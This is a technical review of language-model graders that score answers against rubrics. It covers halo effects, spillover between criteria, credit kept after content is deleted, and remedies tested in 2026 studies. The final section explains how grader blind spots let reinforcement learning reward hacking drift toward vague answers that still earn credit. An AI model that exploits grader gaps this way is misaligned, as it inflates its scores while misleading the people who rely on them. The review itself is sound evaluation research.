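In the ice row of the matrix, heat has five changes and no other off-target criterion has more than two. A halo effect should take a few points off every off-target criterion, because the grader's overall impression has fallen. If the edits were sound, confusion between ice and heat would explain the pattern better.

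### The first systematic test

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this systematically, in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They had noticed that when GPT-3.5 rated news summaries on four qualities, its ratings of different qualities were much more closely correlated than those of human experts. Its ratings of one quality could even match the experts' ratings of a different quality better than their ratings of the same one.

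To find out why, they read about 300 papers, collected the qualities that researchers ask graders to rate, and sorted them into a tree of 11. Fluency, for example, includes grammaticality, so a grammatical mistake should lower both scores but not the score for coherence, which is about how the sentences fit together. They then designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one quality, and applied all 18 to 1,000 texts: 400 summaries, 300 paraphrases and 300 descriptions of data tables. They used simple rules to make four kinds of edit, and GPT-4 with worked examples to make the other 14.

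One summary says that Josh wants a tablet but doesn't know which brand to choose, and that Brian thinks other brands are better than Apple. In the version with conflicting facts, Brian recommends Apple and tells Josh to avoid Samsung at all costs. This contradicts the source conversation, but the sentences are as smooth as before.

Forty annotators judged a small sample of the edits to confirm which scores each edit should lower. With the most detailed definitions, their majority view matched what Hu and colleagues expected for 94.4% of the combinations of edit and quality. Hu and colleagues kept the combinations where the annotators agreed with them, and separated the scores that should fall from those that should stay the same. GPT-3.5 then rated each text from 1 to 5 on one quality at a time, ten times per quality, writing a short analysis before each rating.

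The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average ratings fell after five of the edits. None of the five should affect coherence.

| Edit | Quality it targets | Fall in that rating | Fall in coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.65 | 1.16 |
| Conflicting facts | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | 2.91 |
| Invented details | Non-hallucination | 2.17 | 0.22 |
| Uncommon phrases | Simplicity | 0.80 | 0.04 |
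| Deleted sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Conflicting facts also lowered GPT-3.5's fluency rating by 2.80 out of a possible 4. Deleting a sentence barely changed the informativeness rating, which covers missing content. If these ratings had been checklist verdicts, GPT-3.5 would have failed both parts of an ablation test by still giving credit for missing content and withdrawing credit for content that was still there.

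Neither rewording nor noise can explain a fall of 2.80, since swapping in uncommon phrases lowered coherence by only 0.04 and fluency by only 0.20. Damage from the edit is also unlikely, because the annotators agreed that conflicting facts should not affect fluency. The remaining explanation is the grader's general impression of the text, which a follow-up experiment supports. When Hu and colleagues replaced the criterion with a blank or the single word "Aspect", grammar and contradictions still strongly affected the ratings. The sensitivity seems to come from the model, regardless of the criterion. Explicit instructions to consider only the named quality helped slightly and inconsistently.

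GPT-4, which rated a fifth of the texts, was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at leaving the others unchanged. When a sentence was missing, its overall rating fell by 0.77, compared with 0.10 for GPT-3.5. But grammatical mistakes and contradictions changed more of its unrelated ratings. Prometheus, an open 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically to grade, did worst at both.

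These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and the study used ratings of broad qualities, which are easier to confuse than specific criteria such as "ice the ankle for 15 to 20 minutes through a cloth". Recent graders with narrower criteria seem to do much better. In Wang and colleagues' deletion test, scores on unrelated questions changed about as much as they do on regrading. However, those graders judge each question from passages copied from the report, so a gap elsewhere in the report has little chance to affect the score.

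### Why correlated scores do not prove a halo effect

The spread of GPT-3.5's low ratings looks like the halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch had their graders judge criteria one at a time partly to avoid this effect, and they cite Edward Thorndike (1920) and William Cooper (1981) on it. Thorndike found that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than those qualities plausibly are. Cooper, in a review, distinguished true halo, the real correlation between a person's qualities, from illusory halo, the extra correlation that the rater adds.

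A halo effect and a real correlation between criteria look the same in a table of scores. Suppose careful writers produce 500 ankle answers and careless writers produce another 500. Careful writers meet the ice and warning-signs criteria 90% of the time each, careless writers meet them 30% of the time each, and within each group meeting one criterion is independent of meeting the other. A perfect grader would mark both criteria as met in 405 + 45 = 450 answers, compared with the 0.6 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 360 expected if the criteria were independent across all the answers. Its verdicts on the two criteria would have a correlation of 0.375 without any halo effect. If another grader's verdicts on the same answers had a correlation of 0.6, that grader would be adding to the correlation already in the answers, but we could only tell by knowing that the true figure was 0.375.

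Researchers who study human raters try to remove the true part statistically. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) did this for language models, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five skills, giving all five scores in a single response and repeating the process three times. The analysis estimates how good each essay is, how harsh each grader is and how hard it is to score well on each skill. It uses these estimates to predict every score, then compares the predictions with the actual scores. If a grader's scores for one essay tend to be all higher or all lower than predicted, the grader's general impression may be affecting its separate scores.

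The correlation between these leftovers, which Sunkavalli calls residual halo, averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the models. The raw scores correlated much more strongly, at 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because good writers tend to be good at several things.

Sunkavalli had planned to compare the models with trained human raters who had scored two sets of English essays. Residual halo was close to zero for the raters of one set and 0.26 for the raters of the other, and the pooled value was 0.148. The models' residual halo was 0.116 above the pooled value, just past the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had chosen in advance. But the models and the raters had scored different essays, in different languages, on different skills. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the models score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed all the scores together.

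| | 11 models | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First essay set | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second essay set | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model exceeded the more halo-prone human rater on either set, which reversed the original result. Sunkavalli added this check after seeing the result of the planned comparison, and regards the question as unresolved. The human figures also depend heavily on the method, since the same raters had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the models. The 0.264 is therefore not a fixed property of language models and can't be compared with figures from other studies.

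Even a careful analysis of leftovers can miss a halo that all the graders share. If they all have the same mistaken impression of an essay, the analysis treats that impression as the essay's true quality. The leftovers can also reflect real links between skills. An ablation avoids both problems because it doesn't have to estimate true quality. Removing the ice advice from the ankle answer doesn't change the warning signs, so any change in the verdict on them must have another cause.

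### Side effects of editing for one criterion

Skalnes and colleagues edited answers for one checklist criterion at a time and recorded the verdicts on all the others, which is much closer to an ablation test. They were comparing rubrics written by models with rubrics written by experts, not studying the grader, but their edits also show how often other verdicts change within a single rubric.

They took 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of its seven themes, and left out the benchmark's hard subset. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each question, then edited its answer once for each criterion, to fail the criterion if the original answer met it and to meet it if the original didn't. Each edit started from the original answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded each version three times, and they used the majority verdict.

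With the expert rubrics, making a met criterion fail caused at least one other criterion to fail in 53% of cases. Making an unmet criterion pass caused at least one other to pass in 29%. Skalnes and colleagues interpret this as redundancy: the criteria measure similar things, especially those that an answer already meets. The model-written rubrics were less redundant by the same measure. The prompt that produced them had asked for criteria that don't overlap, so the difference is some evidence for this interpretation.

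The design can't rule out the other explanations. The editor did not see the other criteria, so it could not take care to preserve the content they depend on. Edits that made an expert criterion fail changed nearly twice as many words as edits that made one pass, so they had more opportunity to damage something else. Skalnes and colleagues did not report how often an edit achieved its target, and they did not have experts judge the edited answers. The experiment may therefore have missed real dependences where an edit left the target content in place, and recorded false ones where an edit cut too much.

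A halo effect would produce a similar result. Removing good content makes an answer worse, and the grader's lower general impression could lose the answer a point on another criterion. The grader also graded the whole rubric in a single response, so one verdict could influence the next. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests for that influence by comparing the verdicts a criterion gets when graded alone and when graded with the full set. Taking the majority of three gradings reduces noise, but Skalnes and colleagues don't report how often verdicts changed on a rerun, or any control edits, to show how much noise remained.

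The gap between 53% and 29% may also arise partly because more criteria are met than unmet. HealthBench rubrics have about 11 or 12 criteria, and GPT-5, another model in the study, met 67% of them on these questions. If a rubric has 12 criteria and 8 are met, making a met criterion fail leaves 7 others that could also fail, while making an unmet criterion pass leaves only 3 others that could also pass. If each of these had the same 10% chance of changing, at least one would change in 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% of the edits that make a criterion fail, and in 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the edits that make one pass. These figures are very close to the study's, but the calculation assumes that the criteria change independently and that met and unmet criteria are equally sensitive.

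Another part of the study does account for how many criteria could change. The researchers edited answers to fail or pass an entire rubric, then measured the effect on a different rubric for the same question. Answers edited to fail one rubric also failed between 40% and 70% of the criteria they had previously met on the other. Answers edited to pass every criterion in a model-written rubric met at most 11% of the expert criteria they had previously missed. The asymmetry therefore remains, but these edits were drastic. Making answers fail a whole rubric cut them to between 42% and 62% of their original length, which would affect scores on almost any rubric.

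So the 53% measures how often another verdict changed, and some unknown part of it is spillover. Having physicians judge even 100 of the edited answers would help a great deal. If they agreed that the other criterion had also failed, the cause would be dependence between the criteria or a clumsy edit; otherwise, it would be a grader error.

### When another verdict should change

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric partly by its division into "mutually independent units". If criteria were always independent, every off-target change after a sound edit would be an error, but most HealthBench rubrics contain criteria that depend on each other.

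Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, mapped the links between criteria in all 5,000 HealthBench rubrics. They distinguish prerequisites from activation links. A prerequisite must be met for another criterion's credit to mean much. For example, an answer should get less credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. An activation link determines whether a criterion applies. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer applies only to answers that give clinical advice.

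The rubrics averaged 11.48 criteria and 10.92 links, and 92% had at least one link. Two people checked 180 links, 60 from each of three benchmarks, and found 91.7% of them valid. They didn't look for links the map had missed, so the true number of links could be higher.

That is nearly one link per criterion. Removing the content for one criterion will therefore often affect another that depends on it, and the grader may be right to change both verdicts. This makes the 53% from the same benchmark much less alarming, though it doesn't show how many of those changes were correct.

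Lv and colleagues leave the grader's verdicts alone and adjust the credit afterwards. If p is the grader's probability that an answer meets a criterion, and q is the adjusted probability for a criterion it depends on, the adjusted probability is:

p × [q + (1 − q) × λ]

Here λ is the share of a criterion's credit that the answer keeps when it fails another criterion on which the first depends. λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation link. If a criterion depends on several others, the formula multiplies the bracketed terms together.

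Suppose the sixth ankle criterion, on when to stop icing early, has the ice criterion as a strong prerequisite, and the grader gives a probability of 0.9 that the answer meets the sixth criterion. With the ice advice in place, q is 0.95 and the adjusted value is 0.9 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.86. Removing the advice lowers q to 0.05 and the adjusted value to 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.22, even though the grader's probability for the sixth criterion is still 0.9.

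Spillover has to be measured on the grader's own verdicts, before any adjustment. A tester who sees only the adjusted values would record a large change in an off-target criterion and might mistake the system's intended behavior for spillover. The adjustment can also increase the effect of retained credit on the score. If the grader wrongly keeps q at 0.95 after the ice advice is removed, the answer keeps its point for ice and nearly all its credit for knowing when to stop.

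Developers of graders for AI agents have adopted almost the opposite rule. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for agents that carry out tasks on websites. In one task, the agent had to list the members of the bands NSYNC and Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the one with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and then looked up his net worth. The grader took off points for choosing the wrong singer but not for looking up the wrong singer's net worth.

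Rosset and colleagues did this on purpose, because their earlier rubrics had deducted points for the same mistake more than once. For example, an agent that picked the wrong neighbourhood for a hotel lost more points for then searching there. Under their rule, the grader judges each step by whether it was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time. A separate yes-or-no judgment covers whether the agent achieved what the user wanted. They estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of their grader's improvement in agreement with people, but this rule was one of several changes and they don't report its effect separately.

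Lv and colleagues' approach would give Timberlake's net worth little credit, because choosing the correct singer would be a prerequisite. Either rule can make sense. Knowing that an agent continued sensibly after a mistake is useful when the aim is to find out where it went wrong, but the wrong singer's net worth is no use to the person who asked. In an ablation test, the rule determines whether a changed verdict is correct or counts as spillover, so the tester has to know which rule the rubric's author intended.

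Some criteria stop applying. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a shopping task that asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. Their grader excludes any criterion that doesn't apply from both the points earned and the points available. A plain checklist can't do this. If the ankle rubric said that any answer recommending a painkiller must mention the dose on the packet, deleting the recommendation would leave the grader with nothing to judge under that criterion. It could reasonably return "met", because the answer breaks no rule, or "not met", because the answer doesn't mention a dose.

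The simplest solution is to fill in the matrix before making any edits. For each criterion to be removed, an expert marks whether every other verdict should change, should stay the same or could go either way. Only changes in verdicts that should stay the same count as spillover. This excludes little data. A rubric with 12 criteria has 12 × 11 = 132 off-target cells, and 11 links between criteria would exclude 11 of them, or 8%, with a few more if the links form chains.

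## Which changes to the grader reduce these errors?

The grader in the study by Skalnes and colleagues marks a whole rubric in one response, so it has already written its verdict on the ice criterion when it judges the heat criterion, and the first verdict can influence the second. Asking about each criterion in a separate call removes that influence. Researchers have measured this remedy more thoroughly than most, but it doesn't address other causes of error.

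### One criterion per call

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* names the problem "rubric interference", meaning that the verdict on a criterion changes with the other criteria in the same request, even though the answer and the criterion stay the same. The paper tests for it by judging a criterion alone and then within the full list, comparing short lists with longer ones, reordering the list, and adding criteria from unrelated conversations.

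The table shows how often four open models gave a criterion the same verdict when grading it alone as when grading it in the full list. The test set has about 50 HealthBench conversations, with at most 10 criteria each. The last two columns show results for the same models after the training described below.

| Grader | Verdicts that match | Conversations where all match | Verdicts, after training | Conversations, after training |
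|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 8% | 83.0% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 22% | 87.4% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 34% | 90.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 36% | 88.1% | 36% |

Random variation between runs explains little of this disagreement, because repeated gradings with different random seeds agreed at least 98% of the time. For the largest model, all 10 verdicts matched in 36% of conversations, which is about what scattered disagreements would produce. If each verdict independently has an 88.7% chance of matching, all 10 match in 0.887¹⁰ = 30% of conversations.

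Shorter lists help only modestly. Qwen3-32B's verdicts matched 89.5% of the time with two criteria in the list and 88.4% with eight. List length mattered more on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with ratings from 0 to 4, where the average gap between the two ratings grew from 0.20 to 0.36 points.

Interference can also leave the total unchanged. In one example, Qwen3-14B rated a short answer about business ethics on comprehension, factual support and readability. It gave 3, 3 and 4 out of 5 when it judged the criteria separately and 4, 2 and 4 when it judged them together, for a total of 10 both times.

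The paper's remedy, called SARA, trains a grader to judge each criterion in a list as it would judge that criterion alone. The model first judges the full list and writes an analysis of each criterion. A second copy of the model, whose weights slowly follow the first one's, then processes each analysis with only that criterion in its prompt. Where the two copies assign different probabilities to the next word, training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. Another part of the training preserves the output format. The method needs no human labels, and the trained grader still needs only one call per answer.

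Training helped the three smaller models on HealthBench but not Qwen3-32B. It also requires access to the model's weights and makes responses longer. Qwen3-8B's average response grew from 405 to 611 tokens, and Qwen3-32B's from 466 to 762.

A more basic problem is that SARA treats the separate verdicts as correct. The paper compares both kinds with GPT-4.1's verdicts. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 72.9% of verdicts when judging criteria separately and 77.3% when judging them in a list. Llama-3.1-8B also agreed more when judging a list, while the two larger Qwen models agreed slightly more when judging separately. After training, Qwen3-8B's agreement fell to 70.6% for separate judging and 73.1% for lists. GPT-4.1 isn't an authority on medicine, but these figures don't support assuming that separate verdicts are always better. The paper also notes that related criteria can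 sometimes supply useful context.

Rao and Callison-Burch made the same comparison using human labels. They ran three inexpensive graders (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on nine sets of answers, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one call. They compared each grader with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The grader's accuracy differed significantly from Jev's in 8 of 27 comparisons with separate calls and in 7 of 27 with whole rubrics.

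Interference changes roughly one verdict in nine for a mid-sized open model, but the choice of mode barely affects several newer models' overall agreement with human labels. Both can be true if the changes are as likely to correct an error as to introduce one, or if interference affects the newer models less. An average over thousands of verdicts can't distinguish these explanations.

Grading each criterion in a separate call takes more than 48,000 calls to score one model on HealthBench, instead of 5,000. In Rao and Callison-Burch's runs, though, it cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. One likely reason is that the grader writes an explanation for every criterion either way.

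*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes grading software that makes a separate call for each criterion by default. The paper gives two reasons: a grader that judges several qualities together tends to confuse them, and human raters show halo effects. Separate calls address the confusion better than the halo effects, because each call still contains the whole answer, so a grader that responds to general quality can do so every time. The impression grader from the first section would pass all four interference tests perfectly and still have a target flip rate of zero.

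An ablation test can separate the two influences if the tester grades the same edited answers in both modes, with the full list and with one criterion at a time. If 32 off-target verdicts change in the first mode and 20 in the second, interference probably accounts for the difference of 12. The other 20 need another explanation, such as a lower general impression or rerun noise.

Removing the general impression as well would require hiding the rest of the answer. The graders in Wang and colleagues' deletion test come close to this because they judge from copied passages. However, the copying step may miss a relevant passage, and the answer would then lose a point it deserves.

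### Citing the passage that meets the criterion

A grader that only has to write "met" can give credit for ice when the answer doesn't mention it. If it must also quote the sentence that meets the criterion, it has to find one or make one up, and a program can catch an invented quotation by searching the answer for it.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a grading method called RULERS. A model first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, which the grader uses unchanged for every text. A program divides each text into units such as sentences. The grader then marks each checklist item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites its evidence. The program checks these citations under rules that depend on the type of item. Finally, the method uses up to 200 texts with human scores to convert the results to the human raters' scale.

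Hong and colleagues removed one part at a time to measure what each contributes, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The table shows agreement with human scores, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones.

| Texts | With cited evidence | Without |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.708 | 0.683 |
| Summaries | 0.398 | 0.374 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.529 | 0.509 |
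| Descriptions of structured data | 0.614 | 0.561 |

Agreement fell on all four sets, which is mildly encouraging. But the standard errors run from 0.006 to 0.041, so chance could explain any one of these drops. The scores are also for whole texts, so a small gain in agreement on an essay's total score doesn't show whether the grader stopped giving credit for missing content.

Citation probably helps with some ablations and not others. After a clean deletion, the ankle answer has no sentence about ice to cite. When a vaguer statement replaces that sentence, the grader can cite "Put something cold on the swelling now and then", which is on the right topic. The program would confirm that the quotation is genuine, but the grader could still wrongly accept it. Citation also fits poorly with criteria about the whole answer, such as plain language. Hong and colleagues leave holistic and implicit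 properties to future work.

The citation rule's effect on spillover is harder to predict. The rule requires a passage for a "met" verdict but nothing for "not met", so the grader may refuse credit more readily. If it overlooks the heat advice in an edited answer, it can mark that criterion "not met" with no quotation to check. Tests should therefore include control edits with and without the rule, to show whether a higher target flip rate comes from better checking or from general strictness.

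Wang and colleagues required their graders to cite passages but didn't test a version without citations, so their deletion test can't show how much the requirement helped.

RULERS uses more tokens than a method that asks for one overall score, because the grader has to return evidence for each item, but fewer than a method that makes several calls to rate each trait separately.

### Telling the grader to judge only the criterion

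The easiest fix is to add a few sentences of instruction to the grader's prompt. Two recent papers by overlapping teams include particularly direct instructions.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a grader prompt that covers one criterion at a time and includes the rule that "a failure unrelated to this criterion must not affect its verdict". Under the same prompt, the grader may not add its own requirements or score the answer's overall style. This wording is aimed at spillover and at the added requirements that Peng and colleagues found among the strongest graders' errors.

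*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt with the instruction "Judge only this local criterion, not overall response quality". The prompt also instructs the grader to treat partial satisfaction as a failure, which should make it less likely to keep giving credit when an edit removes only the towel from the ice advice.

Neither paper tests whether its instruction works. The first compares ways of writing rubrics, and the second compares ways of weighting criteria. Each uses the same grader prompt for every method, which is sensible for those comparisons but leaves the prompt's own effect unknown. Hu and colleagues tested similar wording on GPT-3.5, where it helped slightly and inconsistently. Newer models follow instructions better, so that result may not hold for them, but this needs to be tested.

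The two prompts also put the grader's reason and verdict in different orders, which could affect the verdict. *Rubric Armor* has the grader write its reason first, while *Not All Criteria Matter* requires the verdict first, so the written reason can only justify a decision the grader has already made. An ablation test could compare the two orders on the same edited answers.

A strict instruction, like a citation rule, may simply make the grader return "not met" more often, so the tester should also count how many unedited answers lose a point they deserve.

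Adding worked examples to the prompt is a more expensive change, but its effect has been measured. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini-3-Flash five sample answers with the correct verdicts and had it grade students' answers to a college chemistry exam. Its accuracy against the teaching assistants' marks rose from 78.0% without the examples to 80.7% with them. Of the 819 verdicts, 54 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. Many of these verdicts are on the same students' answers, so the gain is less certain than it would be with 819 independent cases. The result also doesn't show which kind of error the examples prevented.

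### Rewriting the criteria

The ice criterion requires ice, 15 to 20 minutes, and a cloth. A grader that finds only two of these has to decide whether two are enough. Splitting the criterion into three, one for each requirement, removes that decision. Cutting the towel from the answer should then change only the verdict on the cloth.

The split expands the ankle rubric from five criteria to seven, so a grader that judges them separately needs two more calls. Unless the rubric's author divides the original point among the three new criteria, icing counts three times as much as elevation. The new criteria also depend on each other, because an answer that doesn't recommend ice can't say how long to apply it. Deleting the whole ice sentence should therefore now change three verdicts.

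In *Rubric Armor*, Yang and colleagues require criteria to be atomic (checking one thing), self-contained (including the facts needed to judge it) and non-overlapping. Their main idea is to find and fix a rubric's gaps before anyone uses it. One model writes a bad answer that passes every criterion, another confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch the fault. They measure accuracy by how often a grader using the rubric gives the better of two answers a higher score. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, average accuracy over nine sets rose from 70.1% to 77.1%.

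That gain came from the attacks and repairs rather than from making the criteria atomic. The prompt for the starting rubrics had already asked for atomic, self-contained and non-overlapping criteria. The average number of criteria also hardly changed, rising from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests.

The attacks mostly found criteria that required too little. In one example, a criterion required a definition of convergence without giving the correct one, and an answer with a wrong definition passed. The repaired criterion includes the correct definition. A tester could easily mistake such a case for retained credit. If the ankle criterion were only "gives advice about ice", a grader would be right to accept "put some ice on it", and changing the grader would not help.

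The best material for studying bad criteria comes from Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. They sorted rubric failures into nine types, a classification they call RIFT, and deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and programming tasks. For eight of the types, a model rewrote, merged, duplicated or deleted up to three quarters of the criteria, producing 720 rubrics with known faults, including subjective language and merged criteria.

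The experiments measure the rubrics themselves, not a grader's verdicts on answers. GPT-5.5 rated each criterion on properties such as how essential it is and how relevant it is to the task. Merging criteria raised the rubric's relevance rating, with a very large effect size of 1.5, and merging more of them raised it further. This happens because a criterion that covers more of the task seems more relevant to it. A developer who lets a model select criteria by average relevance will therefore tend to get compound ones.

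Asking a model to find the fault by reading the rubric is also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly identified the condition of 56.7% of the rubrics, but recognised only 18% of the undamaged ones as sound.

The ankle rubric shows how merging criteria would likely affect verdicts. Suppose the author merges the ice and heat criteria into one worth two points, and the tester deletes the ice sentence.

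| | Separate criteria | Merged criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 4 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |
| Grader gives retained credit | 5 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The same mistake now changes the score by two points instead of one. Even the correct verdict denies the answer credit for its advice to avoid heat, which is still there. How often merging leads graders to make the mistake is an open question, but marking ablated answers with both the original and the damaged rubrics would answer it directly.

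### Stronger models, more reasoning and several graders

Replacing a weak grader can help more than adjusting it. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three models as graders on 80 chatbot conversations, with six criteria per conversation, mostly ratings. With the same settings, Gemini-3-Flash matched 60.4% of the reference labels, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama-3.1-8B 19.4%. Removing the worked examples or no longer shuffling the options changed these figures by less than five points. A language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, and each configuration ran only once, but neither limitation easily explains the 41-point gap between the best and worst models.

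Spending more on a grader that is already good brings smaller gains. In their study of decision models, Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the separate calls with high reasoning effort, which cost between 1.2 and 2.1 times as much. They also tried a higher-priced model from each company. OpenAI's cost about 8 times as much as its cheaper model and Google's 3 times as much, while DeepSeek's cost about the same. Neither change altered the study's main conclusions. The higher-priced models from Google and DeepSeek were older than the cheaper ones, so the comparison tests the effect of price more than the effect of using newer models.

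Reasoning may help graders detect missing content more than it improves their accuracy in general. It helped one of Fox and colleagues' designs for overall grading detect deletions in clinical notes, but a checklist grader may gain less because its checklist already specifies what to look for.

Several graders can outvote one grader's mistake if the others don't make it too. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on seven sets of answers with graded levels. From each set, they took the 12 wrong ratings about which Jev was most confident (84 in all) and checked how the three language models had rated the same answers. Of the models' 252 ratings, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong rating exactly, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. The share was 97.2% with high reasoning effort and 94.8% with the higher-priced models.

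A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, showed a weaker version of the pattern, at 86.5% against an expected 47.9%. On HealthBench's met-or-not-met criteria, the language models repeated 44.4% of its most confident errors, which is more than the expected 24.8% but fewer than half.

Some of these errors may not be real errors, since 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes on the sets with several human raters were on cases where the raters disagreed. The models may also lack rules that the raters knew. On a set of essays by learners of English, human raters put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the language models never put more than 4.2% there. If all the models lack a rule, combining their votes won't supply it. Adding the rule to the criterion might help, but the researchers haven't tried it.

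Majority voting helps less when graders share the same mistakes. Suppose three graders each wrongly retain credit after 20% of ablations. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of cases, so a majority vote nearly halves the error rate. Now suppose that 15% of the ablations fool all three graders, and each makes its remaining mistakes independently. The majority is then wrong in about 16% of cases, a reduction of about four percentage points at three times the cost of a single grader.

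Combining several ratings gave little or no improvement. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the median of several graders' ratings was never significantly more accurate than the best single grader. On the chatbot conversations in *Autorubric*, a majority vote of the three models matched 57.1% of the labels, while Gemini alone matched 60.4%. Repeating the grading three or five times with one model improved Gemini's result by at most 1.1 points and made GPT-5.4-nano's worse.

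Another arrangement runs the cheap decision model first and sends only its uncertain verdicts to a language model. This often saves money, but it improves accuracy only if the language model is right where the decision model is wrong. With inexpensive language models, the arrangement gained at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to choose the cut-off for uncertainty.

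Ablations would be a good way to choose graders for a panel. If two graders still give credit for a criterion on the same answers after the text that met it has been removed, the second adds little. A slightly weaker grader that makes this error on different answers could be more useful.

### Which remedies have researchers tested on edited answers?

No published test here uses single-criterion ablations to compare the same checklist grader with and without a change meant to reduce these errors. The closest evidence uses ratings or scores for whole notes, and most of the rest measures agreement with labels on unedited answers.

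| Remedy | Error it should reduce | Main comparison | Tested on edited answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion per call | Spillover between verdicts | Verdicts in the other mode, GPT-4.1, human labels | No |
| Cited passages | Retained credit after deletion | Human scores for whole texts | Wang and colleagues tested graders that cite, but none that don't |
| Instruction to judge only the criterion | Spillover | None in the two 2026 papers | Yes, by Hu and colleagues: slight, inconsistent gains |
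| Rewritten criteria | Retained credit for vague or partial content | Labels for the better of two answers | No |
| Stronger model | Both | Human and model-written labels | Yes, by Hu and colleagues: GPT-4 lowered the right ratings more often than GPT-3.5, but also more of the wrong ones |
| More reasoning | Retained credit | Human labels | Yes, by Fox and colleagues: one design detected more deletions |
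| Several graders | Both | Human and model-written labels | No |

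## What does a result mean when the grader becomes a training reward?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader gives an answer credit for ice advice it doesn't contain, the score is wrong, and training on it also teaches the model that the advice is optional. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

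### What retained credit does to the reward

The usual reward is the same score that HealthBench gives an answer. With wₖ for the points of criterion k, and vₖ as 1 for a verdict of met and 0 for not met, it is:

R = Σ wₖvₖ ÷ Σ max(wₖ, 0)

Some teams instead award a penalty's points to any answer that avoids it, and divide by the total of all points, positive and negative. The two versions give the same score when a rubric has no penalties.

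Suppose the ice criterion carries 5 of 20 points. Leaving out the advice should lower the reward by 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. If the target flip rate is 75%, the grader deducts those points for only three in four omissions, so the average loss is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19. Spillover can hide this shortfall. If the grader also wrongly withdraws 4% of the other 15 points, the answer loses another 0.04 × 15 ÷ 20 = 0.03, for a total of 0.22. That is closer to 0.25, but 0.03 of it penalizes the model for advice it did give.

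An average cost of 0.19 still favors including the ice. Whether the model learns to include it depends on which omissions the grader misses.

### Why training can do worse than the average

Most of the studies below train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

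For example, eight answers to the ankle question might meet every other criterion, but only four give the full ice instruction. If the grader catches the omission in three of the other four, those three each get a reward of 0.75 and an advantage of −1.29. The remaining five each get a reward of 1.00 and an advantage of +0.77, so training encourages the answer with the uncaught omission as much as each answer with the full instruction.

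If the grader misses omissions at random, this does limited harm, because over many groups the answers that include the ice instruction still score higher on average. But if it always misses the omission in answers that say "Put something cold on the swelling now and then," training reinforces that vague line as strongly as the proper instruction, and the vague line is easier to write.

A tester who looks only at an average can easily miss a type of omission that the grader never penalizes. Suppose a grader withdraws credit after every deletion, wrong value and missing item, but never after a vaguer statement. If the tester makes equal numbers of each edit, the target flip rate is 75%. A model trained against that grader doesn't have to make these changes in equal numbers, so it can shift toward vague statements and lose no credit.

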